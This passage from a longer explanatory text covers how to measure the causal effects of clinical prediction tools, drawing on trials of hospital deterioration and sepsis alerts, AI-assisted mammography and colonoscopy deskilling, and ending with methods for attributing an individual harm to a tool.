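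This design controls for more of the human process than the San Diego one. Patients on both sides of 65 were in the same wards, with the same staff and training, so the effects of those factors largely cancel out. The design measures the combined effect of the alert and the huddle. Gallo and colleagues say they tested a package of model, alert and shared workflow, and cannot tell which part helped.

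They also could not test whether the model picked the right patients. They compared people with nearly identical scores, so the result shows what a huddle does for patients at about that level of illness. Any other way of finding similar patients might have worked as well. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) reports Stanford's own check of the model before launch. At a threshold of 65, about one in five flagged patients needed the rapid response team or intensive care 6 to 18 hours later, and the model flagged only about one in five of the patients who needed either.

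### A score that nurses can add up by hand

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is an obvious baseline. Nurses calculate it by hand, adding points for abnormal breathing, pulse, blood pressure and similar signs. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted deterioration in 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. It defined deterioration as death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

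| Score | AUROC | High-risk readings followed by deterioration | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| eCART (machine learning) | 0.895 | 23.3% | 11 hours |

NEWS was more accurate than Epic's index, the model Stanford used, and eCART, a different machine-learning model, was more accurate than both. The researchers' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART, but this matters less for the comparison between NEWS and Epic's index. Stanford might therefore have had at least as much benefit from holding the same huddle whenever NEWS was high. This is a guess, because a more accurate score does not necessarily lead to better outcomes, and Edelson and colleagues did not study what staff did with the scores. A hospital could test this by keeping the huddle and randomly assigning wards to NEWS or Epic's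 index.

According to Holdsworth and colleagues, Stanford's hospital originally planned to alert only doctors at first and then add nurses one unit at a time. Comparing those stages would have estimated the effect of changing the human process while keeping the model fixed. The regression discontinuity analysis did not make that comparison.

### Outcomes that staff decide

Two of the three kinds of escalation at Stanford are decisions by staff. A huddle could reduce calls to the rapid response team because the patient's own doctor is already at the bedside. It could also reduce transfers to intensive care because the team has agreed to manage the patient on the ward, whether or not that is wise. Both changes would lower the number of escalations without making the patient better off.

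A good alert might increase transfers to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues describe a study of an earlier version of eCART in which these transfers became more frequent and happened sooner, while deaths among high-risk patients fell. Stanford's measure would have counted the additional transfers as harm.

A fall in escalations still matters because it frees intensive care beds. To learn whether patients are healthier, researchers need an outcome that staff do not choose, such as death. In the Stanford study, the estimated death rate was 0.4 points lower with the alert, but the interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Narrowing the margin of error from 6 points to 1 would require roughly 36 times as many patients.

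Staff decisions can also determine who counts as a sepsis patient. The San Diego study counted only people who had a blood culture taken and received at least four days of antibiotics. An alert that prompts more cultures and antibiotics could therefore add milder cases to the count. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before launch and 7.9 after it. If the additional patients had a death rate of 2%, the overall rate would have fallen from 10.3% to about 9.5%, a fall of the size observed, even if the alert saved no one. But winter infections could also explain the increase in patients, and severity scores were almost identical in the two periods, so added mild cases probably don't explain the whole fall in the death rate.

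### Launching at some hospitals before others

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change at a site that launched an alert with the change over the same months at a site that did not:

effect = change at the launch site − change at the comparison site

Suppose the death rate falls from 20% to 15% at a hospital that launches an alert, and from 20% to 18% at one that doesn't. The alert's estimated effect is a fall of 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. The hospitals can start with different death rates, but the estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the alert. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to. This comparison suits any technology that arrives in stages, including the gunshot sensors that police forces install district by district.

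The choice of comparison site determines which effect a study estimates. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes two studies with different kinds of comparison. A Canadian study compared general medical wards that used deterioration alerts and a high-risk pathway with specialist wards that had no alerts in the same period. An American study compared 218 nursing homes that used the same electronic record system, 94 of which also had an added AI feature. Because the software was otherwise the same, the American comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI, although homes that buy an extra feature may differ in other ways.

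Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, ran a much larger staggered rollout. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar 2020) describes how 19 hospitals joined one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. A model estimated each patient's risk every hour and triggered an alert when the chance of deterioration within 12 hours reached 8%. The alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, not to ward staff. A remote nurse reviewed the patient's record and, if concerned, contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, arrange palliative care, or both. The remote nurse then checked that staff were following the procedure. Hospitals in the programme had rapid response nurses on duty day and night, with no regular patients.

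The analysis covered 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert level. For hospitals that had not yet joined the programme, the researchers worked out afterwards when an alert would have fired. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme died, compared with 20.4% of the others. Some of that gap reflects differences between hospitals and a general trend over time. To account for both, Escobar used a regression that extends difference-in-differences to hospitals with different launch dates. It gives each hospital its own baseline and fits a single time trend for all of them. After the researchers also adjusted for patients' illnesses, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

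A regression of this kind partly uses hospitals that have already launched the programme as comparisons for those that launch later. If the programme's benefit grows with practice, some of that growth looks like a general trend, and the estimate can be wrong. The follow-up was also uneven, with almost half of the programme's patients coming from the first three hospitals and about 7% from the last six. The result therefore mostly reflects those first three hospitals, which had many expected deaths.

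If Kaiser's hospitals had been improving care for all patients, those who never reached the alert level should have benefited too. Their risk of death was only 3% lower with the programme, and the interval included no change (0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). This makes a general improvement less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't count against an improvement confined to the sickest patients.

Escobar also looked for changes in care that could explain the lower death rate, such as more frequent vital-sign checks or different treatments, and found none that were clinically significant. The records did not include exactly what doctors did after each alert or when, so the analysis may have missed a real change. Escobar also concedes that a broad cultural change in the hospitals, rather than the programme, could have improved the outcomes.

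Even if the programme caused the whole reduction, the model's share is unknown. No hospital had the remote and round-the-clock rapid response nurses without the model, so the "new process only" cell is empty. Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself credits workflow and close collaboration among staff as well as the electronic tools. A hospital that buys only the model has no good reason to expect 16% fewer deaths.

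### Launching in random order

If a hospital system has to stagger a launch anyway, it can decide the order by chance. This is a *stepped-wedge* trial. Every ward starts without the alert, and at each step a randomly chosen group switches to it, until all of them have it. In words, the estimate is:

effect = average difference between wards with and without the alert in the same period

In practice, a regression does the averaging and also uses the change within each ward when it switches. Randomisation makes wards that switch early similar, on average, to those that switch late, but conditions can still differ from month to month. The design therefore assumes that other changes over time affect all wards similarly.

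The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert like this in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used no machine learning. It fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes 45 wards switching from shadow mode to live alerts in nine successive groups of five. Live alerts went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge them. NEJM Journal Watch adds that staff were trained in how to respond, so this trial also tested the alert together with changes in the human process.

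Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

Simpson's paradox can explain the difference, as it probably did in Penda's 2026 trial, but here the imbalance was between months rather than clinics. Most patients without the alert came in the early months, while most of those with it came later in the pandemic.

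The raw figures compare two different phases of the pandemic, and a Covid diagnosis on admission was more than twice as common in the alert group (11.8% against 5.2%). Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a doctor's critique, therefore goes too far in treating the raw difference as the measure of benefit and concluding that hospitals should not change what they do. But the critique is right that the finding depends on the adjustment. Covid also affected some wards more than others. Hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers had to exclude the months when this happened.

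The size of the adjusted effect is another reason for caution, and a benefit smaller than 15% seems more likely. Only about 15% of patients triggered an alert. If half of all deaths were among them, a 15% reduction in deaths overall would require a 30% reduction in this group, unless the training also helped other patients. Yet their care changed only modestly. For every 100 patients with an alert, about 8 more received intravenous fluids within 12 hours and about 9 more received new antibiotics during their stay. The active alert was also associated with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis and more *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause.

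Nurses acknowledged about 12% of the alerts that were supposed to be hidden, probably because patients moved between wards. This contamination would have biased the result in the other direction, making the benefit look smaller than it was.

The adjusted reduction in SCREEN is almost the same as Kaiser's 16%, though Kaiser's figure covers only patients the model flagged. The studies differ too much to show which alert works better, but they give little support to the idea that an alert needs machine learning to save lives. Using a simple rule does not ensure a benefit either. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes an alert based on NEWS at two Duke University hospitals that fired more than 175,000 times in a year, sometimes over 100 times a day for one patient. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and deaths and transfers to intensive care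 did not clearly change. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged 73% of the alerts on active wards. The number of alerts and what staff had to do about them may matter more than how the score is calculated.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When staff successfully treat high-risk patients, the model's measured accuracy falls, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk of deterioration. If staff don't see the alerts, 200 patients deteriorate, as predicted. If staff see the alerts and prevent half of these cases, only 100 do. The model then appears to overestimate risk twofold, and 90% of its alerts look false instead of 80%. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), point out that the better the model and the response to it, the faster the model will seem to degrade.

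Retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy, can then undo the benefit. The new model estimates a 10% risk for such patients. If the hospital's alert threshold is 15%, the alerts for these patients stop, staff no longer intervene, and the number who deteriorate returns to 200.

At the hypothetical cancer centre that rationed radiotherapy, by contrast, withholding care made predictions of poor outcomes come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues see the same risk in real care for small cell lung cancer, because doctors use prognostic scores to avoid burdening patients who are expected to do badly.

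So a change in accuracy means nothing until one knows how the hospital treated patients before and whom it treats now. For their simplified setting, in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what each change implies. (They measure accuracy by the AUROC.)

| Patients treated now | Patients treated before | If accuracy rises | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
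| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A ward alert that brings extra care to high-risk patients resembles the first row, where falling accuracy is a good sign. In real hospitals, however, accuracy can also fall because the case mix has changed or a data feed has broken.

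They prove a similar result about *calibration*, which means that among patients given a 20% risk, 20% have the event. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatment, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. A hospital that reports unchanged calibration as a success may therefore be using a model that has had no effect on outcomes.

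This applies only when staff can prevent the event that the model predicts. Stanford's model predicts escalations, and the huddles seem to have reduced them, so its measured accuracy should have dropped. COMPOSER predicts the onset of sepsis, but its alert is meant to prevent deaths from sepsis. Boussina and colleagues checked its accuracy every two weeks and never needed to retrain it, but that doesn't show whether the alert saved lives. The alert could even inflate the model's measured accuracy, because the definition of sepsis depends on cultures and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis.

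A concurrent group without visible alerts avoids these problems. In SCREEN's control wards, the rule ran silently while staff worked as usual, so researchers could measure deaths among flagged patients when few people saw the flag. A hospital that turns on alerts in every ward at once has no such comparison group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers instead.

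## Cancer screening: when staffing and skills change with the model

A group working without the model shows what the old way of working would have achieved, but only if its staff still work as they used to. That can change in cancer screening, because hospitals may buy AI so that they need fewer radiologists, and doctors who get used to AI may perform differently without it.

### How the Swedish trial read each scan

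In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial compared this routine with a procedure built around Transpara, a commercial AI system, and randomised 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, describe the steps in the AI group:

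1. Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans would fall at each level.
2. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist saw the score and read the scan. If it had scored 8 or more, she then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
4. If the scan was in the top 1% for risk, her instructions were to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

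In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, and Transpara scored none of the scans. The same 16 radiologists worked for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. In the AI group, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one.

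| | AI procedure (53,043 women) | Two readers, no AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI procedure (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do, but does not show that interval cancers fell.

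Gommers and colleagues also report higher *sensitivity*, the share of known cancers that radiologists found at screening (80.5% with AI against 73.8% without). Sensitivity rises whenever radiologists find more cancers at screening, even ones that would not have surfaced for years. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, so it had 65 more known cancers in total. Randomisation should have made the true number of cancers in each group about equal. Some of the gap may be chance, and the rest must be cancers that the control group still had. Later screening may find these, or they might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance on the second possibility, as most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers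 confined to the milk ducts.

### Three changes in one arm

The randomised comparison used the same sites, months and radiologists for both groups, so a Swedish region can rely on it when considering whether to replace its two-reader routine with this whole procedure. But the AI group differed from the control group in at least three ways: the model determined which scans got a second reader, radiologists saw its scores and marks, and they did far fewer readings.

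These changes may have pulled in opposite directions. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that figure holds in Sweden, reading most scans once cost somewhere between nothing and 0.44 cancers per 1,000. The scores and marks must then have added between 1.4 and 1.9 to produce the net gain of 1.4. The loss was probably small, because the model kept the second reader for the scans most likely to show cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had a score of 10. (That count leaves out any cancers that a single reader missed.)

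The effect of triage was also confounded with the effect of the information it gave radiologists. Scans to be read by one radiologist and scans to be read by two were in separate worklists, so radiologists knew something about a woman's risk before they opened her scan. Lång and colleagues intended this because they expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

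The effect of the reduced reading workload is even harder to assess. The same people read for both groups, so any benefit from the lighter workload probably extended to both. Lång and colleagues estimate the saving among the first 80,000 women at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. A region that adopted the procedure for everyone would free more time than the trial did, and the effect on patients would depend on whether it used that time for biopsies or left posts unfilled. Staffing is therefore part of what the trial tested, and the region could change it afterwards without changing the model.

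Separating the parts would take more arms:

| Additional arm | Compare it with | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every scan, with scores and marks | Two readers, no AI | The AI's information, at full staffing |
| One reader for every scan, no AI | Two readers, no AI | Loss of the second reader |
| Triage by a score that readers cannot see, no marks | Two readers, no AI | Triage alone |
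| Triage with scores shown, no marks | The full AI procedure | The marks |
| A second reader for a random 7% of scans, no AI | Triage by a hidden score | The model's choice of scans |

The last arm uses 7% because 7% of the trial's scans scored 10. Without this arm, nobody could tell whether triage worked because the model chose the right scans or because second readers add little on any scan.

### Studies that fill some of the gaps

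Other studies have kept the number of readers fixed while adding AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist reads each scan. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists used AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results for PRAIM, a study of routine use in Germany, where the programme requires two readers.

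| Study | Readers, with or without AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| AI-STREAM (Korea) | One | 5.0 without AI, 5.7 with it |
| Spanish study | Two | 5.7 without AI, 8.1 with it |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Two | 5.7 without AI, 6.7 with it |

Detection rose in all three, so it can improve without a cut in staffing. The evidence is weaker than MASAI's, since the Spanish study compared its patients with similar women from an earlier period and PRAIM was not randomised. A laboratory comparison cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, also suggests a modest benefit from the AI's information itself. With AI, readers' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 79%, in almost the same time per scan.

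ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, changed the staffing differently, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. Detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%). The AI alone found about as many cancers as the two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's result, and that adding the AI as a third reader alongside both radiologists did better than the usual two.

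The difference between Sweden's gain of 1.4 per 1,000 and Korea's 0.7 can't be credited to triage alone, because the countries screen different women, use different software and differ in how readily they recall people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advised readers not to use the result, because the three studies addressed different questions. None of these studies separates the effect of the scores from that of the marks, or tests triage with the scores hidden.

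*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rules, the update would therefore send more of the easier cancers to two readers, but not more of the cancers that screening misses.

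### Whether the control group stayed the same

In MASAI, the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it. The same radiologists worked some sessions with AI and some without, so their work in the control group could have changed too.

Subtracting the early counts from the final ones gives rough rates for the women screened later of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without. The gap widened partly because the control group's rate fell from 5.1 to 4.6, which would also fit radiologists getting worse at reading without AI. But chance could easily produce a change of that size, and the early counts were preliminary. Over the whole trial the control group's rate was 5.0, and the programme's rate when the researchers planned the trial was about 5. This is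 decent evidence that the control group still represented the old way of working, though there is more reason for doubt in colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which she finds at least one. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as she works.

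*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the launch with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the launch. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

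| Period | AI | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI come to rely on it and become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

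The fall might have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might find fewer adenomas when hurried, but the study did not count the screening procedures that had stopped, so we don't know whether the endoscopists were busier overall. A change in the patients seems at least as likely a cause as hurrying, since people who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas.

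The recorded differences between the patients don't explain the fall. Patients in the second period were younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for both left the estimate almost unchanged. Unrecorded differences could still matter. The records gave no reason for the procedure in 35% of cases in the first period and 40% in the second. In a critique titled *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also points out that the study had no data on *withdrawal time*, how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, which can strongly affect how much the doctor finds.

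Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the two that started near 22% fell much less. Lost skill and a healthier set of patients could each have kept the rate on AI days below 28.4%, so that rate can't distinguish between the two explanations. The study had no comparison centres without AI to show whether rates fell there too that winter.

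It is also unclear whether patients came to harm. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, equally often per procedure in both periods, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect.

### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation" in a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that if AI reliably spots growths, a doctor may sensibly focus on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They see a danger only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, and recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of work with and without it. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish team described its study as generating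 hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

Two other studies found no loss. In Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese centre had AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the system were on the research team. Ordinary improvement over the three years could also have hidden some loss of skill.

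In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
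| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse once the AI was removed than it had at the start. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced ones had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have masked a loss.

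Together, the studies suggest that experienced doctors who use AI for a few months are unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill. A temporary loss remains plausible, though it is probably smaller than six points.

### Switching off and never adopting

After a hospital has deployed a model, "the same staff without AI" can mean two things. Let Y(a,h) be the detection rate, where a is 1 if the AI is on today and 0 if it is off, and h is 1 if the staff have been working with AI and 0 if they never have. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the Polish differences were entirely due to AI:

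| Question | Formula | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| What does AI add compared with switching it off today? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 25.3 − 22.4 = +2.9 |
| What does AI add compared with never introducing it? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 |
| How much unaided skill did staff lose? | Y(0,0) − Y(0,1) | 28.4 − 22.4 = 6.0 |

On these figures, the centres do better on days with the AI than on days without it, but they would have done better still if they had never bought it. The first two results could each be chance, since their confidence intervals run from about −1.5 to 7.5 and from −7.5 to 1.4. But, as in the earlier example of radiologists who had used a model for six months, a larger trial comparing AI days with AI-free days would make only the first result more precise.

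Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors' exposure to AI has inflated the results of earlier trials. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI on other patients, part of that difference may exist because they had become worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou replies that each trial would have to be checked for whether those doctors had used AI before.

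Even if nobody loses any skill, staffing changes can make the AI's measured benefit depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a Swedish region adopts the MASAI procedure and doesn't replace radiologists who retire. Two years later the software fails for a month, and there are only enough radiologists to read each scan once. Based on the meta-analysis figure for the second reader, they would find about 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the old routine and 6.4 with the AI. Screening with the AI would therefore find 1.9 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening during the outage, but only 1.4 more than if the region had never adopted it.

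A hospital planning for outages needs the larger number, and a region that has not yet bought the system needs the smaller one. A region that wants to drop the AI needs a third number, which estimates how well its staff would perform once they had regained their skills and the region had filled the empty posts. The Norwegian results suggest that skills may return within months, but training new radiologists takes years.

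The Polish centres could estimate Y(0,0) only because they had records from before the launch. A hospital that starts measuring afterwards has to estimate it from places that never adopted AI, where the patients and doctors may differ. The hospital may also overlook some of the AI's effects. If a doctor who has grown used to the AI's marks misses an adenoma while the system is off, the AI may have contributed to the miss even though it was logged as off.

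## Finding the cause of a single harmful event

The studies described so far estimate average effects, so they cannot show whether an AI system contributed to a particular missed adenoma or death. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses an invented lawsuit over a patient, Mr. A, who chose to take a painkiller and died, to show how much the average effect can differ from the answer for a single case.

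In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people on the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. From the trial alone, the chance that the drug killed Mr. A is (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%. But in ordinary use, where patients chose whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. Leaving chance variation aside, the drug certainly killed Mr. A, even though it barely changes the average death rate.

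### When two causes are each enough

The law usually uses the but-for test (would the harm have happened without this factor?), but the test can fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a patient died because he was not treated by 2:30. The nurse did not see his alert until 3:00, and the only doctor was operating on someone else until 3:00. If the nurse had seen the alert in time, no doctor could have come, and if the doctor had been free, nobody would have known to call. Neither failure passes the but-for test, which seems to imply that neither contributed to his death.

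The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. The man's illness and the missed alert were together enough to delay his treatment past 2:30. His illness alone was not, so the missed alert was a cause. By the same reasoning, the doctor's absence was also a cause.

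A harder case arises when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. On the ward, suppose a false alarm sends the only doctor to bed 3 at 2:00. At 2:05 staff on another ward ask for her, learn that she is busy and find someone else. Without the false alarm she would have gone to that ward and the man in bed 12 would still have died, so the but-for test does not count the alert software as a cause of his death.

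The Halpern–Pearl definition of *actual causation* describes an event as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's modified version, X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome if some set of other variables (possibly none) had stayed at the values they actually had.
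3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The doctor did not actually go to the other ward. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the false alarm, she is free to treat the man in bed 12, so the false alarm was a cause of his death. The but-for result is still useful to the hospital because it shows that eliminating that false alarm would not have saved him, though a second doctor might have.

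Any such verdict depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that a model of someone's lung cancer cannot identify smoking as a cause if it has no variable for smoking. Similarly, an investigator who includes the alert, the nurse and the doctor, but not the rota, cannot find that understaffing killed the man. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model best describes the world.

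### The probability of necessity

When nobody can reconstruct the event in that detail, rates from similar cases may still give a probability. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the tool, given that staff used the tool and the harm followed. Let RR be the *risk ratio*, which is the risk of harm with the tool divided by the risk without it. Then

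PN = (RR − 1) / RR

if two conditions hold. The first is no confounding. The second is no prevention, meaning that the tool never averts a harm that would have happened without it.

Suppose police make 10 mistaken identifications per 10,000 searches with a face-matching tool and 4 per 10,000 without it. The risk ratio is 2.5, so PN = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, meaning that 6 of the 10 mistakes would not have happened without the tool. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as the criterion for legal responsibility, because PN is then above 0.5.

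If either condition fails, the same two rates can give very different answers:

| Situation | Of 10 mistakes with the tool, how many would have happened anyway | PN |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 4 | 0.6 |
| The tool prevents 3 of the 4 old mistakes and causes 9 new ones | 1 | 0.9 |
| Police use the tool on blurrier photos, which would have led to 8 mistakes without it | 8 | 0.2 |

In the second row, prevention hides some of the harm that the tool causes. Without confounding, the formula therefore gives a minimum, and PN here could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. In the third row, confounding makes the tool look worse than it is. Tian and Pearl show how to correct for this by combining ordinary records with a trial, as in Mr. A's case:

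PN = [P(harm) − P(harm if nobody used the tool)] / P(tool used and harm)

The first term comes from the records of all searches, with and without the tool, and the second comes from the trial. If police made 10,000 searches of each kind, there were 14 mistakes in total. Based on a trial, we would expect 12 (8 + 4) if nobody had used the tool, which gives (14 − 12)/10 = 0.2. This is the exact value if the tool never prevents mistakes, and a minimum if it sometimes does.

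A tool can be the probable cause of a particular harm even if it reduces harm overall. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and no confounding. Exposure raises the risk from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall, the risk falls from 45% to 25%, but at least 60% of the exposed people who were harmed would have escaped harm without exposure. A hospital could be right to keep such a tool and still owe compensation to most of the patients harmed when its staff used it.

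Small counts add uncertainty. If the figures of 10 and 4 came from only 10,000 searches each, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.8 to 8. The upper end corresponds to a PN of about 0.87, and the lower end is compatible with the tool causing no extra mistakes.

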